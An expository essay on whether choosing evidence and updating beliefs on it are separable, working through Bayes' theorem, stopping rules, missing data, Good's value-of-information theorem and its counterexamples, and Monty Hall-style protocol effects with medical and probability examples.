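# Whether Choosing Evidence Can Be Separated from Updating on It

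## What it means to select evidence and to update on it

A learning agent selects which observations to treat as evidence and changes its beliefs in response to them. Doctors, juries, polling firms and computer programs that ask questions before answering one all do both. Probability theory gives an exact rule for changing beliefs, and epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and belief, has studied that rule more closely than it has studied selection. Saint-Croix (2024), in *The Epistemology of Attention*, points out that updating correctly on new evidence is only one step in forming a belief. The world produces far more potential evidence than anyone can take up, so it has to be narrowed down before any updating starts. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers disagree about how distinct selection and updating are, partly because "distinct" can mean several things.

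### One patient, one test

Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a patient has an illness at 0.30. A test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy people. The patient tests positive. How probable is the illness now?

Out of 1,000 such patients, 300 are ill, and 240 of those test positive. Of the 700 who are healthy, 140 test positive as well. That makes 380 positive results, 240 of them from people who are ill, or about 63%. With H for the illness and E for the positive result, the same calculation is

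$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The formula is Bayes' theorem. The 0.30 is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the 0.63 is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. A *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true: 0.80 if the patient is ill, 0.20 if not. People can easily mistake the 0.80 for the posterior, and the error grows as the illness gets rarer. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, gives the example of a disease that affects 2.5% of people and a test that is wrong for 5% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Although this test is much more accurate than the one above, a positive result raises the probability of disease only to about 0.33.

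Bayes' theorem only relates probabilities that the doctor holds at one time. The rule for changing them is a separate norm, *conditionalisation*, under which the new probability of a hypothesis should equal its old probability given the evidence learned. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, adds the proviso that the evidence must represent everything the agent learns. The entry *Bayesian Epistemology* in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* includes the same proviso, along with a procedure that makes the rule easy to picture. Before the result, the doctor faces four possibilities: ill and positive (0.24), ill and negative (0.06), healthy and positive (0.14), and healthy and negative (0.56). The positive result rules out both negative possibilities, so their probabilities drop to zero. The other two keep their ratio of 12 to 7 and scale up until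 they sum to 1, which gives 0.63 for ill and 0.37 for healthy. The ratio stays fixed because the result is positive in both possibilities and so cannot, by itself, favour either.

This arithmetic has no term for who chose the test or why. The formula returns 0.63 whether the doctor picked the test at random or because she hoped for a particular answer, and whether the laboratory ran it once or ran it three times and reported only the result it liked. Whether 0.63 is the right answer in each case depends on the protocol, the rule that fixes which evidence the agent receives in each possible situation.

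The same gap exists when the evidence is itself uncertain. Suppose the test strip has faded and the doctor is only 90% sure that it reads positive. Under a generalisation of conditionalisation that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965, she takes a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. Her probability of illness would be about 0.63 after a positive result and 0.10 after a negative one, so her new probability is 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.58. But the 90% came from her glance at the strip, and the rule gives the same answer whether that glance was careful or careless. *Conditionalization* raises the worry that, without some further account of evidence, only the axioms of probability constrain what an agent updates on.

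### Selecting before and after the observation

*Selection before observing* means choosing where to look, what to ask or which test to run before the result is known. Investors do this when they stop checking their portfolios in a falling market, which economists call the ostrich effect. *Selection after observing* means noticing, keeping or reporting only part of the evidence that has already arrived. For example, someone might read a whole article and then manage not to think about it. Both examples come from *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the many ways people avoid free and useful information.

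The line between selecting evidence before observing it and selecting it afterward is not always sharp. Golman and colleagues are willing to classify glancing at a headline and skipping the article either way. It probably helps to ask what the reader had seen. The reader had seen only the headline, and so ignored one piece of evidence and declined to collect another. In a survey they cite of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result, and 23% of that group said they were afraid to. Only the laboratory had observed the result, so for the patients this was selection before observing. If the patient and laboratory are counted together as one agent, it was selection after observing. The classification is therefore affected by where the agent's boundary lies, which can be a matter of choice for an AI system made of several programs.

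A 1967 laboratory experiment mixes the two kinds more thoroughly. Timothy Brock and Joe Balloun played people speeches obscured by static, which the listeners could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers worked harder to clear the static from a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than from one affirming it, and non-smokers did the reverse. With each press, listeners chose what to hear next based on what they had just heard.

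The *selector* is whatever in an agent does the selecting, of either kind, and the *updater* is whatever turns a prior belief and a piece of evidence into a new belief. The two need not be separate modules, and it is not always obvious which is at fault. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people revised their opinion of their own ability more after good news than after bad. This looks like a fault in the updater if the bad news registered as fully as the good, but the fault is in the selector if people half-ignored the bad news. The revised opinions alone cannot show which happened.

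Much of this selection is called attention. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes its core as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Overt attention is close to selection before observing, because moving the eyes changes the light that reaches the retina. Covert attention is close to selection after observing. In a typical experiment, people keep their gaze on a central point while a cue directs them to a spot at the edge of vision, and they judge what appears there better even though the input to the visual system can be identical. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, "attention" is a calculation that weights and mixes the internal representations of the words in a text. Lindsay finds that this calculation has more to do with encoding each word well in its context than with allocating limited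 resources, and suggests that its nearest relative in psychology may be priming, the effect by which reading "hospital" speeds up recognition of "doctor". The shared term does not show that a transformer selects evidence the way a person does.

An AI system's "belief" here means a measurable state that guides its predictions and actions, and does not imply that the system is conscious. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the word in roughly this way in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. They treat an agent's belief as a probability distribution over the hidden facts of its task, which they call an analytical abstraction, and look for measurable proxies for it. In one of their tasks, the agent questions a simulated patient and scores every candidate diagnosis as the answers come in. The researchers track by how much the correct diagnosis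 outscores its closest rival. These scores are only a proxy for belief, because an agent could in principle write down one set of numbers and act on another.

### Using all the evidence one has

The *requirement of total evidence*, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950, is on the border between selecting and updating. Under this norm, an agent should base its probabilities on all the relevant evidence available to it. Suppose the patient takes the test twice, with independent errors, and gets one positive and one negative result. If the patient is ill, the chance of that pair in that order is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the patient is healthy, it is 0.20 × 0.80, also 0.16. The results cancel, and the probability of illness returns to 0.30. A doctor who applies Bayes' theorem to the positive result alone gets 0.63 without making any arithmetical mistake.

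Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes argued in the 1960s that the probability axioms already settle whether she is updating badly or selecting badly. If she is certain of some fact F, then P(F) = 1, so P(H) = P(H | F). Her probability for the illness must therefore already reflect F if her beliefs are coherent. On this argument, the requirement adds nothing to the rules for coherent belief.

In *The Principle of Total Evidence*, Schurz (2024) considers the argument insufficient. Real people estimate a probability from the few relevant facts they recall, and they need a norm that requires them to recall the rest. Even a perfectly coherent agent can evade an unwelcome fact, because the axioms allow it to lower its probability for that fact from nearly 1. Schurz's example is a person in a sunny region who wants to keep believing in a 20% chance of rain after the barometer has fallen, which makes rain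 95% likely. This seems right as far as it goes, because coherence constrains how beliefs fit together, and a person can restore the fit by dropping the evidence. The requirement to use all one's evidence then needs its own justification, and Schurz finds one in I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Using the evidence one already has is also different from gathering more. A doctor who has one test result and uses it has met the requirement, even if a better test was available.

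### Four claims in the word "separate"

Calling selection and updating separate may mean that one norm applies to how an agent chooses its evidence and another to how it responds. Saint-Croix discusses a case from the philosopher Susanna Siegel that makes this plausible. A hiring committee is prejudiced against a candidate from an out-group, so its members notice mostly the weak points of the application. The evidence they end up with supports rejecting the candidate, and they do. They may have responded correctly to that evidence, but the pattern of attention that produced it was faulty, so good updating is not enough. It remains open whether the missing norm is epistemic, meaning that it concerns the accuracy of beliefs, or practical, like the norms for spending time and money. If accuracy governs both activities, their norms may differ less than the case suggests.

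In statistics, the claim is usually that the correct posterior does not depend on how the evidence was selected. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, recalls that "naive promulgators" of Bayesian inference used to say this about survey data, and calls the view slightly misguided. Donald Rubin had shown in 1976 that the usual analysis tacitly assumes an *ignorable* design. Roughly, selection is ignorable when it gives no information about the hypothesis beyond what the recorded evidence gives. *Modeling accounting for data collection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, gives the example of someone who reports ten rolls of a die, all sixes. If those were the only rolls, a fair die would produce such a run about once in 60 million attempts. If the person rolled 60 times and reported only the sixes, the reported rolls would be the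 same, but ten sixes is the number to expect from a fair die.

Engineers also ask whether they can design or train evidence selection and updating separately. According to *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025), neuroscientists study what attention does in early sensory areas separately from how higher areas generate the signals that direct it. Machine learning has no such division, Gros argues, because components trained separately develop incompatible internal representations and cannot exchange information. Zou and colleagues divide an agent's behaviour in their analysis into choosing the next action and revising the belief, but a single set of parameters produces both.

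Finally, "separate" can mean that an outsider can check either selection or updating on its own. Zou and colleagues tried something similar. They held an agent's sequence of actions fixed, so that it received the same observations, and replaced its updater with a hand-written rule or a stronger model. Any difference in the outcome then had to come from the updating. Informative actions were associated with high reward much more reliably under the stronger updater than under the agent's own. Final results alone would therefore understate how good a selector is when it is paired with a poor updater.

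An answer to one of these questions need not settle the rest. Suppose a clinic has one office that orders tests and another that only computes probabilities. The clinic can staff and train the offices independently, but if the ordering office forwards only positive results, the computing office will get the posterior wrong unless it knows about the filter. Conversely, a single network trained as one piece might select its tests in an ignorable way, so that the correct posterior depends only on the recorded results. Two norms can also differ without being separately checkable. Suppose a patient hears that the test was positive and still puts the probability of illness at 0.30. The patient may not have taken in the result, or may have taken it in and refused to revise the estimate. These failures may well violate different norms, but the reported number alone can't show which one occurred.

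## The view that selection is a practical choice and updating follows afterwards

Epistemologists have usually treated the choice of what to find out as a practical one, made by weighing advantages and disadvantages like any other choice. Recent work on inquiry has begun to challenge this approach, which Pettigrew (2024) describes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. The approach has strong mathematical support. An agent's reasons for asking a question drop out of the calculation of the posterior as long as they carry no private information about the hypothesis. And once we know how the agent will update, we can calculate what each question is worth to it.

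### Why the reasons for a query cancel

Suppose an agent puts a query $q_1$, gets the answer $a_1$, chooses $q_2$ in the light of both, and continues for $n$ rounds. Let $h_t$ be the record of all queries and answers up to round $t$. If hypothesis H is true, the probability of the whole record is a product with two factors for each round:

$$P(h_n \mid H) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(q_t \mid h_{t-1}, H)\; P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, q_t, H).$$

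The factor for $q_t$ describes the selector, and the factor for $a_t$ describes how the world answers. Now suppose the selector works only from the record, perhaps with a coin toss thrown in. It has no other route to the truth about H, so its chance of choosing $q_t$ is the same whether H is true or false. In symbols, $P(q_t \mid h_{t-1}, H) = P(q_t \mid h_{t-1})$. These terms appear in the numerator of Bayes' theorem and in every part of the denominator, so they divide out:

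$$P(H \mid h_n) = \frac{P(H)\prod_t P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, q_t, H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\prod_t P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, q_t, H')}.$$

For the patient in the previous section, the odds of ill to well are 12 to 7 after one positive result. The doctor then orders a more accurate test, which detects 90% of cases and gives false alarms in 10% of healthy people, with errors independent of the original test's. It comes back positive. That result is nine times as likely if the patient is ill, so the odds become 108 to 7, and the probability of illness is 0.94. The doctor may order the second test after every positive result, or only on Tuesdays, or because she is hoping for a negative. The probability is 0.94 in each case, because her choice draws on no information about the patient's health beyond what is already in the record.

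The calculation changes if a colleague ordered the test after seeing a biopsy that settled the diagnosis. If this colleague orders it for 60% of ill patients and 20% of well ones, the order alone triples the odds of illness to 36 to 7, and the doctor's probability should rise to 0.84 before any result arrives. The positive result then raises the odds to 324 to 7, a probability of 0.98. A decision not to test would also have been evidence, and would have lowered her probability from 0.63 to 0.46.

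A defender of separation can explain this case fairly easily. The doctor who stays at 0.94 has handled both test results correctly but has overlooked a third piece of evidence, the fact that her colleague ordered the test. She can update on that fact as she would on any other evidence. But to do so she needs to know how often the colleague orders the test for each kind of patient, so her updating depends on a model of how someone else selects evidence.

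Her own orders need different treatment. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, argues that an agent has to distinguish its actions from its observations because the two call for different changes of belief. An action is an intervention, which sets a variable directly and so cuts its usual link to its causes. A trainee who had picked up the colleague's ordering habits but never saw a biopsy would raise her probability to 0.84 with no information if she read her own order the way she reads the colleague's.

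### Stopping rules and missing data

Deciding when to stop collecting data is also a choice of query, since at each step the agent either asks for another observation or stops. The statistician George Barnard proposed in 1947 that the reason for stopping doesn't affect what the data show. L. J. Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, heard the idea from Barnard in 1952 and thought it "so patently wrong" that it was a scandal (quoted in Shaw 2019, *Statistical Inference*), but he later became one of its best-known defenders.

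Berger and Wolpert (1988) derive Barnard's claim from the likelihood principle in their book *The Likelihood Principle*. Under this principle, all the evidence that data carry about an unknown quantity is in the likelihoods. A stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by 1 if the rule halts at the observed data and by 0 if it doesn't. This factor is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels as the query terms did.

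They illustrate what happens otherwise with a scientist who has 100 measurements, averaging two standard errors from zero. By the usual 5% convention, this is significant evidence of an effect. But classical statisticians judge a method by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, so a careful one has to ask what the scientist would have done with a weaker result. The scientist would have taken another 100 measurements. Under that plan a false alarm could occur at either of two tests, so the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors and the same data are no longer significant. The scientist collects the second batch and reaches 2.2, which would be significant if there were no plan for a third batch. But the scientist would have taken one if a grant were renewed. Significance now depends on the grant decision, so the scientist asks for the renewal to be turned down.

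Classical statisticians have a reason for asking about a researcher's plans. Suppose a researcher keeps sampling until the average is three, or even ten, standard errors from zero. Berger and Wolpert accept that the researcher will eventually reach that threshold even if there is no effect, and that analysing the result as if the sample size had been fixed in advance would be a serious error by classical standards. Error statisticians conclude that likelihood ratios measure only how well rival hypotheses fit the data, not how reliable the procedure was. The disagreement continues. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, uses optional stopping as a dramatic illustration of it.

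Suppose the doctor repeats independent tests on a well patient, intending to stop once her probability of illness reaches 0.95. She starts at odds of 3 to 7 and needs 19 to 1, so the accumulated results have to favour illness by a factor of about 44. Among well patients this factor averages 1 after any fixed number of tests, and no stopping rule can push its average above 1. If more than one well patient in 44 ever reached the target, the average would exceed 1. So she will wrongly reach 0.95 for at most about 2% of well patients, however long she keeps testing. This protection depends on her prior, which gave "well" a probability of 0.70. An analyst who spreads probability smoothly over every possible size of effect gives an effect of exactly zero no probability, so the bound doesn't protect that analyst when the effect really is zero. Bayesians such as I. J. Good and the error statisticians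 agree on this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the reliability of the procedure belongs in a measure of evidence.

Barnard himself retreated somewhat. In a 1962 discussion with Savage, reproduced in *Barnard's Birthday* (2013), he held only that the stopping rule is irrelevant "in certain circumstances". Berger and Wolpert similarly require that, given the data, the reason for stopping must not depend on the unknown quantity. A colleague who halts the testing because the biopsy has come back violates this condition. They add that the stopping rule matters a great deal to the design of an experiment, and that the hardest part of the theory is deciding at each stage whether to take another observation. On their account, the same rule is central to the planning but irrelevant to the conclusions, which is a very clear form of the separation view.

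In surveys and trials, the issue arises when data are missing. *Inference and missing data* (Rubin 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that produced the gaps. First, the data must be *missing at random*: given the recorded data, the chance of this pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. Second, the parameters that govern the gaps must be distinct from those under study, so that learning about one gives no information about the other. A clinic that gives the sharper test only to patients with a positive original test meets the first condition, because the gaps depend entirely on recorded results. The second would fail if clinics ordered more tests wherever the illness was common, since the ordering rate would then be evidence about the illness rate.

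For inferences based on repeated sampling, Rubin also requires the data to be *observed at random*, meaning that which values are missing does not depend on the recorded values either. The clinic's sensible rule fails this condition, and an agent that chooses each question based on the last answer will nearly always fail it too. This helps explain why the separation view appeals mostly to Bayesians.

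### What a query is worth

If the posterior doesn't depend on why the agent asked a question, the agent can choose questions for their usefulness. Suppose treating the patient has a value of 10 if the patient is ill and −5 if not, and doing nothing has a value of 0. At a probability of 0.30, treatment has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the doctor does nothing and expects 0. If she can run the original test first, she will treat after a positive result and do nothing after a negative one. She then treats the 24% of patients who are ill and test positive and the 14% who are well and test positive, for an expected value of 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 5 = 1.7. The test is therefore worth 1.7 to her, and she should be willing to run it if its drawbacks amount to no more than that on the same scale.

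Good's theorem, which he published in 1967, is that free evidence of this kind never lowers the expected value of a decision. For each act $a$ and possible result $E_k$, let

$$g(a,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u(a,H_i),$$

where $u(a,H_i)$ is the utility of the act if hypothesis $H_i$ is true. This is the share of the act's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is $E_k$. An agent who acts without looking must choose one act for all results, while an agent who looks can choose the best act for each:

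$$\sum_k \max_a g(a,k) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_k g(a,k).$$

The left side can't be smaller, because the agent who looks could ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximise total income. Such a government does at least as well by giving each state the tax regime that suits it best as by imposing one regime on them all.

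The gain is zero when no result would change the act. The sharper test alone is worth 2.35 to the doctor. Adding the original test is worth nothing, because she would still treat exactly when the sharper test was positive. If the sharper test costs 1 and the original is free, the original is the better choice, with a net value of 1.7 against 1.35. Pettigrew stresses that this way of valuing evidence is more useful than the theorem itself, because we can subtract the cost of each query and compare queries with one another, or with ending the inquiry and doing something else.

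The result is older than Good's paper. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces it to Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who published a version in 1931, after a year's visit to Cambridge. Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities that take more data into account. A card drawn from a full pack has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). If the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Hosiasson answered that someone betting on the fuller evidence can expect to gain at least as much as someone betting on less. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a two-page note that he never published, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archive in 1986.

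Good also hoped to justify Carnap's requirement of total evidence. Critics could object that the theorem applies to gathering new evidence, not to using evidence one already has. Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is an observation like any other. If so, selecting evidence after observing it is also a decision problem. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, think he confused the maxim to gather new evidence with the maxim to use all the evidence one has, which is part of setting up a Bayesian model. Good's reply seems right for a doctor who has to open a patient's file to see last year's results. It doesn't fit a result that her probabilities already reflect, since she can no longer choose whether to look at it.

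### Taking the updater as given

To value a query, the agent must predict what it will do with the answer. Pettigrew makes this explicit by defining the value of evidence relative to an updating plan, which assigns a response to each thing the agent might learn. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, notes that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise and then choose the best act. In his example of a failure, a prisoner expects a worm in his brain to make him conditionalise on the opposite of whatever he observes. If our doctor had that problem, she would treat after negative results and do nothing after positive ones. The same test would then be worth 0.06 × 10 − 0.56 × 5 = −2.2 to her, so she would be better off without it.

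Skyrms also shows that Good's conclusion can hold even if the agent does not expect to learn any definite proposition. It is enough, roughly, that she trusts her future opinion, meaning that she now gives a claim probability 0.6 on the supposition that she will later give it 0.6. The cause of the change of mind does not matter. This covers the faded test strip from the previous section, which left the doctor only 90% sure of a positive. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence in the form of likelihood ratios. A selector therefore does not need to know how the updater works, provided it has good reason to trust the results.

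### When free evidence is bad

Good's proof is valid, so any counterexample has to violate one of its premises. Ahmed and Salow's first counterexample targets the premise about what counts as an observation. You glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and you can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points to 53, your evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so your evidence favours "even" although the true position is odd. The same happens at every position, so your evidence always favours the wrong answer. Now someone offers you bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Before looking, you should decline both. After looking, you would give the wrong answer a probability of two thirds and buy the losing bet. You know this in advance, so you should refuse to look.

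Good assumed that an observation identifies one of several possibilities that don't overlap, but here the possibilities do overlap. You also can't solve this by asking which evidence you received, because knowing that would tell you exactly where the hand was. Pettigrew reports that the theorem would hold for any evidence if agents could conditionalise on having received it instead of on its content. Philosophers dispute whether an agent who can't tell what its evidence is could do this. The exception looks real but fairly narrow, since a doctor reading a printed test result, for example, knows which result she has read.

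Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes cases where looking does more than inform. For example, reading a summary of a crime novel spoils the novel. Bradley and Steele would reply, fairly it seems, that such information isn't free. Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to dismiss. You can take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white if she foresaw that you would look, and $2 in the white box and nothing in the black if she foresaw that you wouldn't. You think the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, you take the white box and expect $1. If you look, you become confident that she foresaw this and take the black box, which before looking you expect to contain only 50 cents.

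The trouble arises because the act of looking carries information about the boxes, much as the colleague's order carried information about the patient, and not because of the weather. The cancellation result also requires queries that reveal nothing about the hypothesis beyond what is on the record, so such cases threaten both halves of the separation view. They matter mainly where someone else can anticipate what the agent will ask.

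Other exceptions depend on which decision theory the agent follows. Schwarz's calculation assumes causal decision theory, on which an act's value depends on what it would bring about. On evidential decision theory, an act's value depends partly on what it indicates about how things already are, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails there. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evidential agents take only the opaque box. If they could look inside first, they would take both boxes whatever they saw. Taking both is a sign that the million is missing, so they decline to look.

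Expected utility theory itself is open to question. In Maurice Allais's problem, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. A lottery of 100 numbers can represent both choices so that they differ only in the prizes for numbers above 11. Someone who learned that the number was 11 or below would then face the same choice in both problems, and so would be at least open to reversing one of the original preferences. In the problem where that preference might reverse, the free information looks harmful beforehand. Ahmed and Salow take no stand on whether these preferences are rational, but they think reasonable people could hold them.

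Their substitute for Good's advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so for free. The agent need not learn the answer, since a computer could place the agent's bet according to a fact the agent never discovers. On this account, the value comes from fitting the act to the world, and observing and updating are one way to do that.

Imprecise probabilities cause a different problem. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles divided between them in unknown proportions. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly 0.5, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1. Suppose you learn which urn was chosen. You don't know what is in it, so your probability for black becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, and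 the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. An agent who judges each option by its worst expected value would then refuse the bet and get 0. The agent would foresee this and pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

Bradley and Steele keep imprecise probabilities and blame the cautious rule. They favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability function the agent entertains. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows the agent to do so. This guarantee is weaker than Good's because it does not ensure that the agent will always welcome free evidence.

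### From better decisions to more accurate beliefs

So far, a query's value has come entirely from a decision, such as whether to treat. Pettigrew also sets out a version of the theorem, due to Graham Oddie in 1997, in which the value comes from accuracy. A belief can be scored by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the doctor's probability and the truth, counting "ill" as 1 and "well" as 0. At a probability of 0.30, she expects a squared error of 0.21. If she runs the original test and conditionalises, her expected error falls to about 0.14.

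Oddie's result covers every *strictly proper* measure of accuracy, meaning one on which anyone with coherent probabilities expects them to be more accurate than any particular alternative. The doctor therefore expects 0.30 to be more accurate than any other single number, but expects to do better still by running the test and updating. These expectations are consistent because updating on the test leads to 0.63 in some cases and 0.10 in others, and the doctor expects each to turn up mostly where it is closer to the truth than 0.30. True evidence can still mislead, as in Pettigrew's example of someone who gives sun 10%, wind 40% and rain 50% on a day that is sunny. On learning that it is sunny or windy, this person moves to 20% for sun and 80% for wind, and becomes slightly less accurate overall.

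A test can be expected to improve accuracy even when it has no practical value. Once the doctor had the sharper test, the original one was worth nothing to her treatment decision, but it would still reduce her expected squared error from about 0.084 to 0.067. Someone who thinks selection is purely practical can say this improvement gives her a reason to run the test only if she cares about it. Pettigrew allows for an exchange rate between accuracy and practical benefit. He also allows some questions to carry more weight than others, so that a small gain in accuracy about the fundamental nature of reality can outweigh a large one about the number of blades of grass in a neighbour's lawn.

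Accuracy can also justify the updating rule. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that, for any question whose possible answers don't overlap, planning to conditionalise on the answer gives the highest expected accuracy of any available plan, provided the answer received is true. An agent can therefore settle how to update before it knows which question it will ask. To choose the question, however, it has to assume how it will update on the answer.

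## The view that how evidence was selected changes what it shows

When updating, an agent can ignore its reasons for asking a question only if those reasons depend on nothing beyond the record. But much of the evidence people use was selected by someone who knew more than the record contains, such as a company reporting its own results. Even if such a report is entirely true, an agent who conditionalises on its content can reach the wrong probability. Statisticians and computer scientists who study these cases hold that what a piece of evidence shows depends on the protocol used to select it as well as on its content.

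### A host with a choice of doors

The best-known case is the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host knows where the car is and must open a different door with a goat behind it. He opens door 3. Should you stay with door 1 or switch to door 2?

You have learned that the car isn't behind door 3. Doors 1 and 2 began with equal chances, so naive conditioning, which looks only at the content of the evidence, gives each of them 1/2. But if the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, while if it is behind door 1 he could have opened door 2 instead. Let $q$ be the probability that he opens door 3 when he has that choice. Then

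$$P(\text{car behind 1} \mid \text{host opens 3}) = \frac{\tfrac13 q}{\tfrac13 q + \tfrac13} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

If the host tosses a fair coin, $q = 1/2$, so door 1 keeps its original chance of 1/3 and switching doubles your chance of winning. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, $q = 0$ and the car is certainly behind door 2. The naive answer of 1/2 is correct only when $q = 1$, meaning that he opens door 3 whenever his rules allow it. Even then, naive conditioning is wrong when he opens door 2. It gives door 1 a chance of 1/2, but this host opens door 2 only if the car is behind door 3, so the correct chance is 0.

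Grünwald and Halpern work through a puzzle with the same structure in *Updating Probabilities*. A prison will execute two of its three prisoners, and prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. At least one of them must die, so *a* expects to learn nothing about himself. Yet naive conditioning lowers his chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. This is a mistake, because he could foresee the drop before the jailer spoke, and correct posteriors don't move in a direction that the agent can foresee. In the Monty Hall problem, the correct posteriors for door 1, weighted by how often the host opens each door, average 1/3 for every value of $q$.

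Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, describes a different host for whom the naive answer is right. You have settled on door 1 but haven't said so. The host decides to make things easier for you, wherever the car is, and tosses a fair coin to choose which of the two goat doors to open. He opens door 3. He had a 1/2 chance of doing so whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so each of those doors now has a probability of 1/2. You have seen the same goat behind the same door as before. Jaeger describes the difference between the cases as the difference between an event occurring and someone observing it.

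### The space an agent conditions in

Grünwald and Halpern trace the error to the set of possibilities the agent works with. The *naive space* contains only the ways the world might be, which here are the three positions of the car. The *sophisticated space* pairs each of these with what the agent might observe in it. For the original host, it has four members:

| Car behind | Host opens | Probability |
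|---|---|---|
| door 1 | door 2 | $(1-q)/3$ |
| door 1 | door 3 | $q/3$ |
| door 2 | door 3 | $1/3$ |
| door 3 | door 2 | $1/3$ |

When the host opens door 3, two rows remain, with probabilities in the ratio $q$ to 1. In the naive space, the same event rules out one position of the car and leaves the other two equally likely, because that space doesn't include $q$.

Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin stated the condition under which the two calculations agree in 1991. A report is "coarse" if it narrows the truth down to a set of possibilities instead of just one. *Coarsening at random* means that a given report is equally likely in every situation compatible with it. Suppose a report that the truth lies in the set $U$ has the same probability $c$ in every situation $w$ in $U$. Then

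$$P(w \mid \text{report } U) = \frac{c\,P(w)}{\sum_{w' \in U} c\,P(w')} = \frac{P(w)}{P(U)},$$

which is the naive answer. The protocol cancels, as the agent's own queries did in the previous section. If the report were instead twice as likely in one situation as in another, the correct odds between them would double, and naive conditioning would miss the change. So naive conditioning is right about everything in $U$ exactly when the condition holds for $U$. Rubin's "missing at random" is the special case in which the coarse report is a record with gaps.

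Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every protocol only if the possible reports never overlap. A laboratory that always reports its result as either positive or negative meets this requirement, since no result fits both reports. This is probably why simple examples of Bayes' theorem can leave out the protocol.

### A true report about a die

*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where the reports do overlap. Someone throws a fair die out of your sight and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If both statements are true, they flip a fair coin to choose which one to tell you. You are told that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. What is the chance that it is a 3?

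After the first report, the chance of a 3 is 1/6, whereas naive conditioning gives 1/4. In 6,000 throws, each number should come up about 1,000 times. Every 1 and every 2 leads to the first report, as do half of the 3s and half of the 4s, so there are about 3,000 such reports. About 500 of them follow a 3, which gives 1/6. About 1,000 follow a 1, so the chance of a 1 is 1/3.

A different way of choosing between the reports wouldn't make naive conditioning correct. Suppose some protocol satisfied coarsening at random. After a 1, only the first report is true, so it has probability 1. That report is also true after a 3, so the condition requires it to have probability 1 then too. After a 5, only the second report is true, so by the same reasoning it must also have probability 1 after a 3. The probabilities of the two reports after a 3 would then add up to 2 instead of 1, so no protocol for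 these two reports can satisfy the condition.

The proof works for any die that can land on 1, 3 and 5, fair or not. Grünwald and Halpern show more generally that a protocol that uses two overlapping reports can satisfy the condition only if the truth is certain to lie in the overlap or certain to lie outside it. For larger sets of reports, Jaeger gives a quick test that requires no probabilities. The condition fails whenever one situation allows every report that another allows and at least one more. A 1 allows only the first report about the die and a 3 allows both, so these reports fail the test. The original Monty Hall host fails it too, since he can open only one door when the car is behind door 2 but either of two when it is behind door 1.

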